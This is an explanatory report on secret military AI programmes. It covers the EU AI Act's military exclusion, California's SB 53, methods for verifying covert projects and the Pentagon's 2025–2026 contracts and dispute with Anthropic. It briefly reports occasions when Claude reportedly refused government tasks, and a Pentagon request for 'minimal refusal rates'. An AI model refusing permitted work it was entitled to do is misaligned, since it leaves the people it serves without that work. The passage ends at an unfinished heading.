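# Secret military AI programmes and the limits of regulating frontier AI

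## What is a secret military AI programme?

A secret military AI programme is artificial intelligence work that a state does, or pays a company to do, for its armed forces or intelligence agencies and keeps at least partly hidden. Such programmes complicate AI regulation because most AI laws exclude military and national security work, and because a state could hide the work from other states. The most concerning models are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier model can write software and answer expert science questions, and a bank and an air force can both use the same model.

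People use the phrase "secret military AI" for at least three different situations, and arguments about regulation often slide from one to another.

### Three situations under one name

In the best documented situation, a company trains a model for the open market, and an armed force then installs a version of it on classified networks. Information is classified when the law restricts it to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. The American levels include Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Scientific American reported that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use in late 2024, and that for a while Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. In May 2026 the US Department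 of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on networks that it labels Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 holds information up to the secret level and level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department disclosed these systems in a press release, but what officers type into them is secret.

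A state could instead train a frontier model itself, or hire a contractor to train one, and classify the work from the start. Public information about such programmes consists mostly of forecasts and designs. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, run from the secure rooms where officials handle classified material. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, has outlined a "Manhattan Project for AI" as a project that the US government starts, that pools private companies' computing resources, and that spends a share of national income on computing similar to what the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme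 spent at its peak.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost around 0.4 percent of US national income a year, or about $100 billion in today's terms, as Lawfare points out. The army ran the Manhattan Project as a classified effort, while civilians ran Apollo in public. A state-led AI project could likewise be secret or public.

A state that buys AI models is different from one that trains them, but news coverage can blur the distinction. When Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) opened with the Pentagon working "to develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools, the official in the story was describing efforts to install a different language model, not to build one in a government laboratory. In a borderline case the same month, the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models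 on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review. Until then, the models could be used to read classified documents but not trained on them. The training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of an existing model, so the company would already have done the expensive general training elsewhere, under whatever civilian rules applied there.

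The remaining kind of programme is secret in the most familiar sense: a state hides it from other states. No international agreement currently limits how large a model a state may train, so such a programme would breach nothing now, though it might breach a future agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, groups the methods for covert projects separately from those for monitoring declared organisations. It does so because inspectors already know where a declared laboratory is, but would first have to find a covert one.

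### Exempt, covert, and hidden from whom

An exempt programme is lawful AI work that civilian AI rules do not cover because it serves military or national security purposes. It may be publicly known. A covert programme is AI work whose existence or scale a state hides from other states, possibly in breach of an agreement.

A national security exclusion is a clause that exempts military AI programmes from a law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the EU AI Act's exclusion of exclusively military, defence or national security systems the clearest example and notes similar clauses across its sample. It adds that separate rules govern AI in these fields, but that governments often do not publish them. Outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from no rule, which makes it hard to support a claim that military AI is either well governed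 or lawless.

A commercial model on a classified network can be exempt from civilian AI rules without being covert. Nobody hid the May 2026 agreements from Beijing, for example. The same could be true of a model that a state trains itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralised US project keep open the option of turning away from a race towards AGI, and that the government fund a team to develop methods for checking treaties, including on-site inspections. The work inside such a project could be classified and exempt, but the plan makes sense only if other states know that the project exists. A programme could also be covert without being exempt, if a state hid a large training run inside a nominally civilian company. The AI law would formally apply to the run, but no regulator would know about it.

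Secrecy also depends on the audience. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept, a US news site, had to sue to obtain. The officials who signed the contracts had seen those records before the public did. Some members of a legislature may receive classified briefings that they cannot repeat to voters. A foreign rival may know more than the public or the legislature. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how other states passed satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The public's ignorance of a programme is therefore weak evidence that rivals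 did not know about it, and a parliament may be unaware of a programme it funded even after rivals have found it.

Companies also keep AI work secret when no military is involved. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced. Some gap is certain, because companies test models before they sell them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that this gap could make the most capable systems increasingly invisible to the public and policymakers. A rule that applies only once a product reaches the market would not cover these unreleased systems, whether or not a government helped develop them.

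### What goes into a frontier model

Whether a state could build a frontier model in secret depends on what it would have to gather. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Skilled people put the three together. Compute requires specialised chips, usually thousands of them wired into one system, and a great deal of electricity to run them.

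Models learn from data, much of it text and images from the internet. States also have surveillance reports and battlefield assessments that companies lack, though these help with military subjects more than with general ability. Algorithms are the methods and code that turn data into a trained model, and a better algorithm can make up for a lot of hardware. Sastry and colleagues mention the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, whose inventors needed no more data or compute than earlier researchers already had. The experts who could contribute to frontier AI, or to the design and manufacture of its chips, number in the hundreds to thousands, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

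Regulators have focused on compute because the other inputs, data and algorithms, are hard to control. People can copy training data or explain an algorithm to others while the original owner still has it, but a chip can be in only one place. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that help regulators: large computing sites are detectable, governments can exclude users from the hardware, the amount of compute is measurable, and very few firms make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. It also reports that the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, so a developer that lost access to new chips would fall behind quickly.

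Compute is still an imperfect basis for regulation. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how gains increasingly come from work done after the main training run, including methods that let a model use more computing power while it answers a question. A rule that counts only the operations in the main training run will therefore understate what some models can do. The same report notes that larger training runs still help, and that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Specialised systems can also perform impressively in a narrow field on far less compute. A targeting system that runs on a small computer, for example, may be very dangerous without being near the frontier. Sastry and colleagues single out specialised military AI as something that compute rules will probably not catch.

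### The vocabulary of control

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 1.5 × 2.25. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs a developer uses to train a model.

To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 5,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 has 10,000 H100-equivalents. Capacity multiplied by time gives training compute. An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) and deliver 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the total is

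10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

That figure is also a legal compute threshold, an amount of training compute or computing capacity above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. Epoch AI argued that the pooled American project described above could carry out a single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 20,000 times the EU threshold. The estimate accounts for limits on electricity but assumes ample money and political support.

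An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a government licence for it. The familiar example is a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival country. A stranger one came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from two of its newest models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. (RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

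Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a version in which developers would have to register before any data centre could rent them enough chips for a large training run.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Cold War arms treaties relied on satellites that photographed missile sites. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests methods such as counting chips and measuring their energy use. It also warns that self-reporting by developers cannot replace outside checks.

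### The worry

Licences, thresholds and reporting duties apply to companies with a public address and a product to sell, and a classified laboratory has neither. It can read every paper that civilian researchers publish, but has no duty to share its own work. If the rules work as intended and civilian laboratories slow down, work on the same capabilities continues in secret for customers who want weapons and intelligence, with no outside evaluator to notice when a model behaves badly. Rival governments cannot inspect one another's programmes, so each assumes the worst of the others and exempts its own. Voters see companies obeying the rules and conclude that frontier AI is under control. On this view, regulation helps to move the most dangerous work to where the fewest people can watch it. Aschenbrenner grants that plans for licensing frontier AI "seem well-intentioned", but he doubts them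 and expects the national security state to take over.

The worry that secret military programmes limit the regulation of frontier AI depends on three separate conditions. A programme must be exempt from regulation, hidden from outsiders, and at the frontier. If it is exempt but everyone can see it, a legislature can change the law and a rival can propose a treaty. If it is perfectly hidden but two years behind, it is not developing frontier AI.

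A secret military AI programme that is excluded from one statute may still be subject to other rules, published or unpublished. How the law applies also depends largely on when a model becomes military. A company that trains a model for the public and later adapts it for a defence ministry has already gone through the stage at which many civilian duties would apply.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects a covert project to leave a substantial money trail, since frontier AI costs so much, and suggests tracking the relatively few people able to do the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds satellite and infrared images of suspect sites to these methods. It acknowledges that some search methods would struggle to find a data centre under water or otherwise well concealed, and suggests that whistleblowers and records of who holds which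 chips could still expose the project if a state split it among small sites.

Evidence so far suggests that a secret US military AI programme would buy frontier technology from companies and sometimes lag behind them. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, describes its approach as "commercial-first". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some US national security agencies were short of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in May 2026. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home was enough for work that would take four hours on government systems. But all of this evidence comes from one unusually open government, and an agency that had moved ahead of the frontier would have little reason to disclose it.

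## Which AI laws exempt military work?

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*). Legislators gave their reasons in Recital 24, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, which help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which simplified parts of the Act in July 2026, rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the military exclusion unchanged.

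### Article 2(3), clause by clause

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act begins by excluding areas outside EU law and preserving member states' powers over national security. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the legislators had little choice.

The Act's exclusion depends on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind courts, use live facial recognition as an example. If an intelligence agency uses the software to gather intelligence, the Act does not apply. But a company that offers the same software to both the police and the agency must make it comply with the Act, because it is no longer selling exclusively for national security. The agency can still use that product for intelligence work without having any duties under the Act.

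The exemption applies whether a ministry or a company does the work. Armed forces buy much of their technology, and a clause limited to state bodies would have regulated contractors for work that an army could do unregulated in its own laboratory. A private laboratory's classified contract can therefore fall outside the Act as fully as a military laboratory's own project.

The Act normally applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. The last part of Article 2(3) exempts systems that run abroad if people in the EU use the output only for military, defence or national security purposes. An American system could therefore analyse satellite images in Virginia for an army in Poland without coming under the Act.

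According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the Act covers a military system as soon as someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily. Whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure that it complies. For example, a police force that borrows an army's surveillance software for a football match must check it before switching it on. Police work does not count as national security merely because it protects the public. The Act also covers the EU's own police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex.

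The Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian product, whether or not the army modifies it. The company that sold the product still has its duties under the Act towards everyone else.

What counts as "military" is less certain. The Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only systems for military purposes, and ECNL (2022), a European group that works on civil society law, asked whether those purposes would include peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. The final text added "defence", and Recital 24 refers to the EU's common defence policy, which includes such missions, so the exclusion probably covers peacekeeping. It does not cover humanitarian work, so soldiers who use a mapping tool on a peacekeeping patrol could come under the Act if they then use it for flood relief.

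### A public model with a classified variant

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It sells the model to the public through a chatbot. It then trains a copy further on classified documents and supplies the result to an EU country's defence ministry.

The Act treats models and systems separately. The model is the set of trained parameters, and the system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot with an interface and a search tool. Different companies can provide the model and the system, and duties can arise at both levels, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. In this example the company provides both.

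Article 2(8) keeps the company's research and development outside the Act while it is training and testing the model. Once it sells the model, it must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and give information to businesses that build on the model. Because the model is above the threshold, the company must also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that the duty to manage systemic risk covers the model's whole life, including development before release. A company that plans a public release therefore has to consider the rules during training, even though the Act does not regulate training itself.

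The ministry's system is outside the Act as long as the ministry uses it only for defence. Under the Act, the company has no duty to assess how officers use the system, and the ministry has no duties as a user. If the ministry lends the system to the police, the police must make it comply. If the company sells the same system to a bank, the company must comply as the provider.

The Act is less clear about the *model* inside the ministry's system. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models, while the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention both. Read literally, Article 2(3) does not exclude a general-purpose model as such. The company could argue that supplying one ministry under a classified contract does not place a model on the market, and that regulating the model would intrude on national security powers that the same article protects. The company's reading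 seems more likely to prevail, because regulating the system's central component would defeat much of the purpose of excluding the system. But only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

A contractor, rather than the original developer, might make the classified variant. Under Commission guidance from July 2025, a business that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification is large. As a rough test, the Commission counts a modification as large if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 10²⁵ FLOP in this example. Training a model further on a ministry's documents would usually take far less compute, so the contractor would not become the provider of a new model.

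The exclusion thus removes the classified variant from the Act but leaves the public model covered. It matters most when a company trains a model and supplies it only to a defence ministry. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) doubts that companies will build many such systems merely to avoid the Act, because security agencies often depend on commercial technology and a separate product for them might not be profitable. That is plausible for most software, but a state that wanted a secret frontier model badly enough could fund an unprofitable one.

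### Models that stay inside the developer

OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such internal use. The answer matters for secret work because a developer could keep a model in-house without any military contract.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments for and against coverage. The simplest argument for coverage is that the Act applies when a company puts a system "into service", which includes supplying a system for its own use in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a public authority that builds its own tool to predict benefit fraud, and then uses it, has put that tool into service. The Act also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, with no exemption for those that built the system themselves. An American laboratory could come under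 the Act if its staff in Paris use an internal coding agent, or use results that the agent produced in California.

The main argument against coverage is that the Act's duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97 also states that those duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo replies that, under the same recital, a model counts as being on the market when a company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A frontier model needs tools and access to other software before it can do much useful work, so most internal uses would involve a system and bring the model within the Act.

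The Act also excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A laboratory might claim that this covers an internal model that helps to design its next model. Pistillo thinks the exclusion is narrow, and compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled experiments from research to develop a product. On that comparison, a model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but one that speeds up the company's training pipeline would not. Pistillo admits that the comparison is imperfect, because some pure science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is done on a huge scale.

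Pistillo concludes that the Act covers most internal use, though he calls the question open. His argument is persuasive for a commercial laboratory with European staff, but it does not apply to a laboratory that works entirely outside the EU and shares nothing with anyone inside it. If a member state's defence ministry runs the laboratory, the exemption in Article 2(3) applies anyway.

### How far "national security" stretches

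EU law limits what governments can treat as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about laws requiring telecoms companies to keep customers' data, the Court of Justice defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, for example against terrorism. In other cases it has held that road safety and the organisation of the courts do not qualify. It has also held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by claiming that a measure protects national security.

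According to Verfassungsblog, a site where legal scholars debate public law, Article 2(3) conflicts with these rulings. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the court held that an activity fell outside EU law only if it was purely governmental. If a state imposed duties on private companies in a field that EU law covered, EU rules applied. But Article 2(3) exempts both public and private bodies. Since the EU's treaties take priority over its regulations, a future ruling could narrow the exemption.

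There are fairly good reasons to think the data cases matter less for military AI. In those cases, governments were trying to escape EU laws that otherwise applied to them, while the AI Act's legislators deliberately left military work out of the law. A laboratory also chooses to sign a defence contract, whereas a telecoms company has to obey a surveillance law. Finally, the court's rulings concern national security, which Article 2(3) lists separately from military and defence purposes. A stricter court would probably affect intelligence services and border forces more than an air force's language model.

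The rulings already limit some classified work through data protection law. According to Verfassungsblog, EU data protection law still applies if a security agency's system relies on personal data collected by private companies. A company that trained a classified model on such data would have to obey data protection law even if the AI Act did not apply. These rules protect the people whose data is used, but they do not limit how capable the model may become.

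### Arguments for and against the exclusion

Recital 24 defends the exclusion on the grounds that member states are responsible for their own security, that security work has special operational needs, and that international law is better suited to regulating military force. Secrecy is another reason, because the AI Act relies heavily on documents that companies publish or show to civilian authorities, and a full account of a targeting system's weaknesses would help an enemy.

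Critics worry about military AI moving into civilian use. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says that checking a system when it enters the civilian market is too late, because by then regulators cannot fully examine how its developers collected the data or trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that one check would not be enough, because military systems keep changing.

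Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disagreed that military AI lacks rules, pointing to the procurement, certification and operational standards that suppliers have to meet in practice. Armies do set conditions when they buy equipment, but defence ministries write those conditions largely for their own needs. They have more reason to test whether a system works in battle than how it would treat a welfare claimant five years later.

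The EU also pays for some of this technology. Besliu describes two projects under the European Defence Fund: FaRADAI, an €18 million project that includes AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on managing cyber incidents in military networks. Companies in both projects also make products with civilian uses. No EU institution has the authority to track the systems after the projects end.

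Neither critics nor defenders of the exemption say much about frontier training. The critics mostly want to protect civilians from surveillance tools, and the defenders want armies to keep control of their operations. Deleting Article 2(3) would satisfy many critics, but the Act would still not apply to research before a system enters service or reaches the market. A state could train a very large model under that research exclusion without mentioning national security.

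### Europe's AI treaty and American state laws

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. States also do not have to apply the convention to national security work, but that work must still respect international law, including human rights law. According to a Verfassungsblog post, this exemption is hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights contains no general exclusion for national security.

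The AI convention places duties on states, and each state can choose how to apply the convention's principles to private companies. A company with a defence contract therefore has no duties under the convention for that work. If a security agency used the company's system to violate someone's rights, the victim could still rely on human rights law against the state.

Unlike the AI Act, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has no general exclusion for military work. It imposes duties on companies that train frontier models, whatever the models are for, so a private company that trained a large enough model under a Pentagon contract would still be a frontier developer under California law. SB 53 is also clearer than the AI Act about models that stay in-house. Pistillo notes that it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use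 of frontier models.

However, SB 53 makes several exceptions for federal work and national security. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Developers may remove information from published documents to protect national security. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a Pentagon contract that forbade a disclosure could override the duty to make it. SB 53 therefore nominally covers a private developer's classified work, but the public might learn very little about that work under the act.

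The US Constitution also prevents states from directly regulating the federal government's operations. States therefore could not use SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315, whatever their wording, to license or inspect a model that a federal laboratory trained for itself. Private contractors do not automatically share this protection, and usually have to obey state laws that treat everyone alike. To withhold information about classified work, a contractor in New York or Illinois would need an exception in the state's act, or would have to argue that federal secrecy law overrides it.

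### What applies to military AI instead

The international law preferred in Recital 24 is mainly international humanitarian law, which governs how states and armed groups fight. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and take precautions before attacking. These duties apply whether or not they use AI to choose targets. But a state breaks none of these rules by training the world's most capable model in a closed laboratory without using it in an attack.

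Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that are studying, developing or buying a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit it. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn the results.

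Article 36 reviews are difficult to apply to general-purpose models. If an army connects a model to a missile and lets it pick targets, lawyers have a weapon to examine, but they may decide that the same model is not a weapon when analysts use it to summarise intercepted messages. Article 36 does not limit the model's size or general abilities in either case, although a review could stop an army from using it in a particular weapon.

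The Pentagon has a more specific policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in urgent cases.

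Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, which are among the more worrying uses of a frontier model. It also does not treat a chatbot that suggests targets as an autonomous weapon if a person decides whether to fire. These limits make sense in a weapons policy, but they mean that the directive cannot serve as a general law for military AI. The department can also rewrite it without asking Congress.

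President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came closer to regulating frontier models themselves. According to Pistillo, it directed the Commerce Department to focus its testing on capabilities such as automating the development of other AI models. A companion framework restricted how national security agencies could use AI. For example, it barred them from removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

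It is unclear whether agencies still have to follow the memorandum. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum, and told officials to review the actions taken under that order. His order did not specifically revoke the memorandum, but agencies may have stopped applying it, so it is not a reliable safeguard now. Even under Biden, the memorandum encouraged agencies to adopt frontier AI and did not limit the size of the models they could train.

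## What are armed forces known to be doing with frontier models?

Armed forces mostly buy frontier models from companies or download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and then adapt them. The best evidence for this is signed contracts, followed by public statements from named officials, though they usually have a policy to defend, and then statements from named people outside government. Unnamed sources are the weakest evidence because only the reporter can judge them. Most of the good evidence comes from the United States, where journalists can sue for government records and the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 in a public dispute with one of its suppliers.

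### The July 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to adapt models that the companies had already trained. It could spend up to $200 million on each contract, according to CDAO (2025). The full $800 million would be less than 1 percent of what a national AI project on the scale of Apollo would cost in a single year.

The contracts were not public until The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of them and their amendments, many heavily redacted. Biddle found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They had also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. Officials could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief officials on how their newest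 models performed and where the technology was heading. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI.

According to the contracts, one purpose of these briefings was to help the department "avoid strategic surprise" from the next generation of models. If the department already had a stronger model of its own, it would have little need to pay companies for such forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the arrangement. She told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

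Later amendments added more products to the list, but the government blacked these out. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company's engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted. Biddle found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so this absence is weak evidence that the contracts lack oversight terms.

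### A request for fewer refusals

Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help in making a bomb. This is awkward for an army, whose staff ask about bombs as part of their work. In one version of OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

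Whether OpenAI agreed is disputed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same number. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the released version was the executed one, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and removed it when the company objected.

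Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon made the request, which is about as well documented as anything in this field. No one has proven that OpenAI agreed to it.

### Classified networks and classified training

In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told technology executives at a White House event that the military wanted advanced models on both unclassified and classified systems. Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks* relayed this account from Reuters, which cited two unnamed people. Michael publicly confirmed the substance in March, when he said that the department had deployed OpenAI's models "in the last few weeks" and that Google's Gemini would follow, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026).

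The change was less settled than the announcement of eight suppliers in May suggested. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that all eight, including SpaceX, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection, had signed formal agreements. But a Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times, in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), that some companies did not yet have formal contracts. An unnamed source told the newspaper that Nvidia's deal covered its Nemotron models and not its chips.

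It is harder to establish what officers do with the models. According to Biddle, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the US military had also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Neither report makes clear how much Claude contributed. "Target identification" could mean that it summarised reports for an analyst, or that it proposed which building to hit.

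In all these uses the model only reads classified documents. The plan reported in March 2026 would also train models on them. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models did.

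Training a model on classified data creates its own security problem, because the secrets can end up in the model's parameters, warns MIT Technology Review, as quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Access to a document on a server can be limited to specific readers, but a model trained on that document may repeat parts of it to anyone allowed to use the model, including people with no need to know. This gives the Pentagon a reason to keep the number of such models small and restrict access to them, which would also make them harder for outsiders to study.

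The only source for this account is an unnamed defence official who described a plan. That is decent evidence of what the Pentagon wanted in March, but very little evidence that any company has since done it.

### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This chronology comes from the company's own court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

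The word "lawful" mattered because American agencies can lawfully buy a lot of data about Americans, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers. A promise to obey the law would not rule out feeding that data to a model.

Talks collapsed in February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to replace them. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. On 4 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Anthropic notices designating it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The designation, normally given to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

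Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that the designation was also invalid under the statute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

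On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Defense Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling covers Defense Department work and does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

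The ruling rested on weaker evidence than the label suggests. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

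On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

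Meanwhile the Pentagon moved its work to other models. Michael told reporters in September that it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, including everything on Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence and targets, and would move the rest by the end of the month. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, as Vincent reported. Michael is a named official with direct knowledge, so his 90 percent figure is probably about right, but his account of what users prefer deserves less trust because he was defending his own decision.

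Michael's description of the dispute has also shifted. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the commentary site Freedom Bunker. Those limits are much broader than the two that Anthropic says it kept. He may have been describing the company's older usage policy, or the two sides may disagree about what the final offer contained. Outsiders cannot tell which without the text of that offer.

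### Can a supplier's terms limit a military customer?

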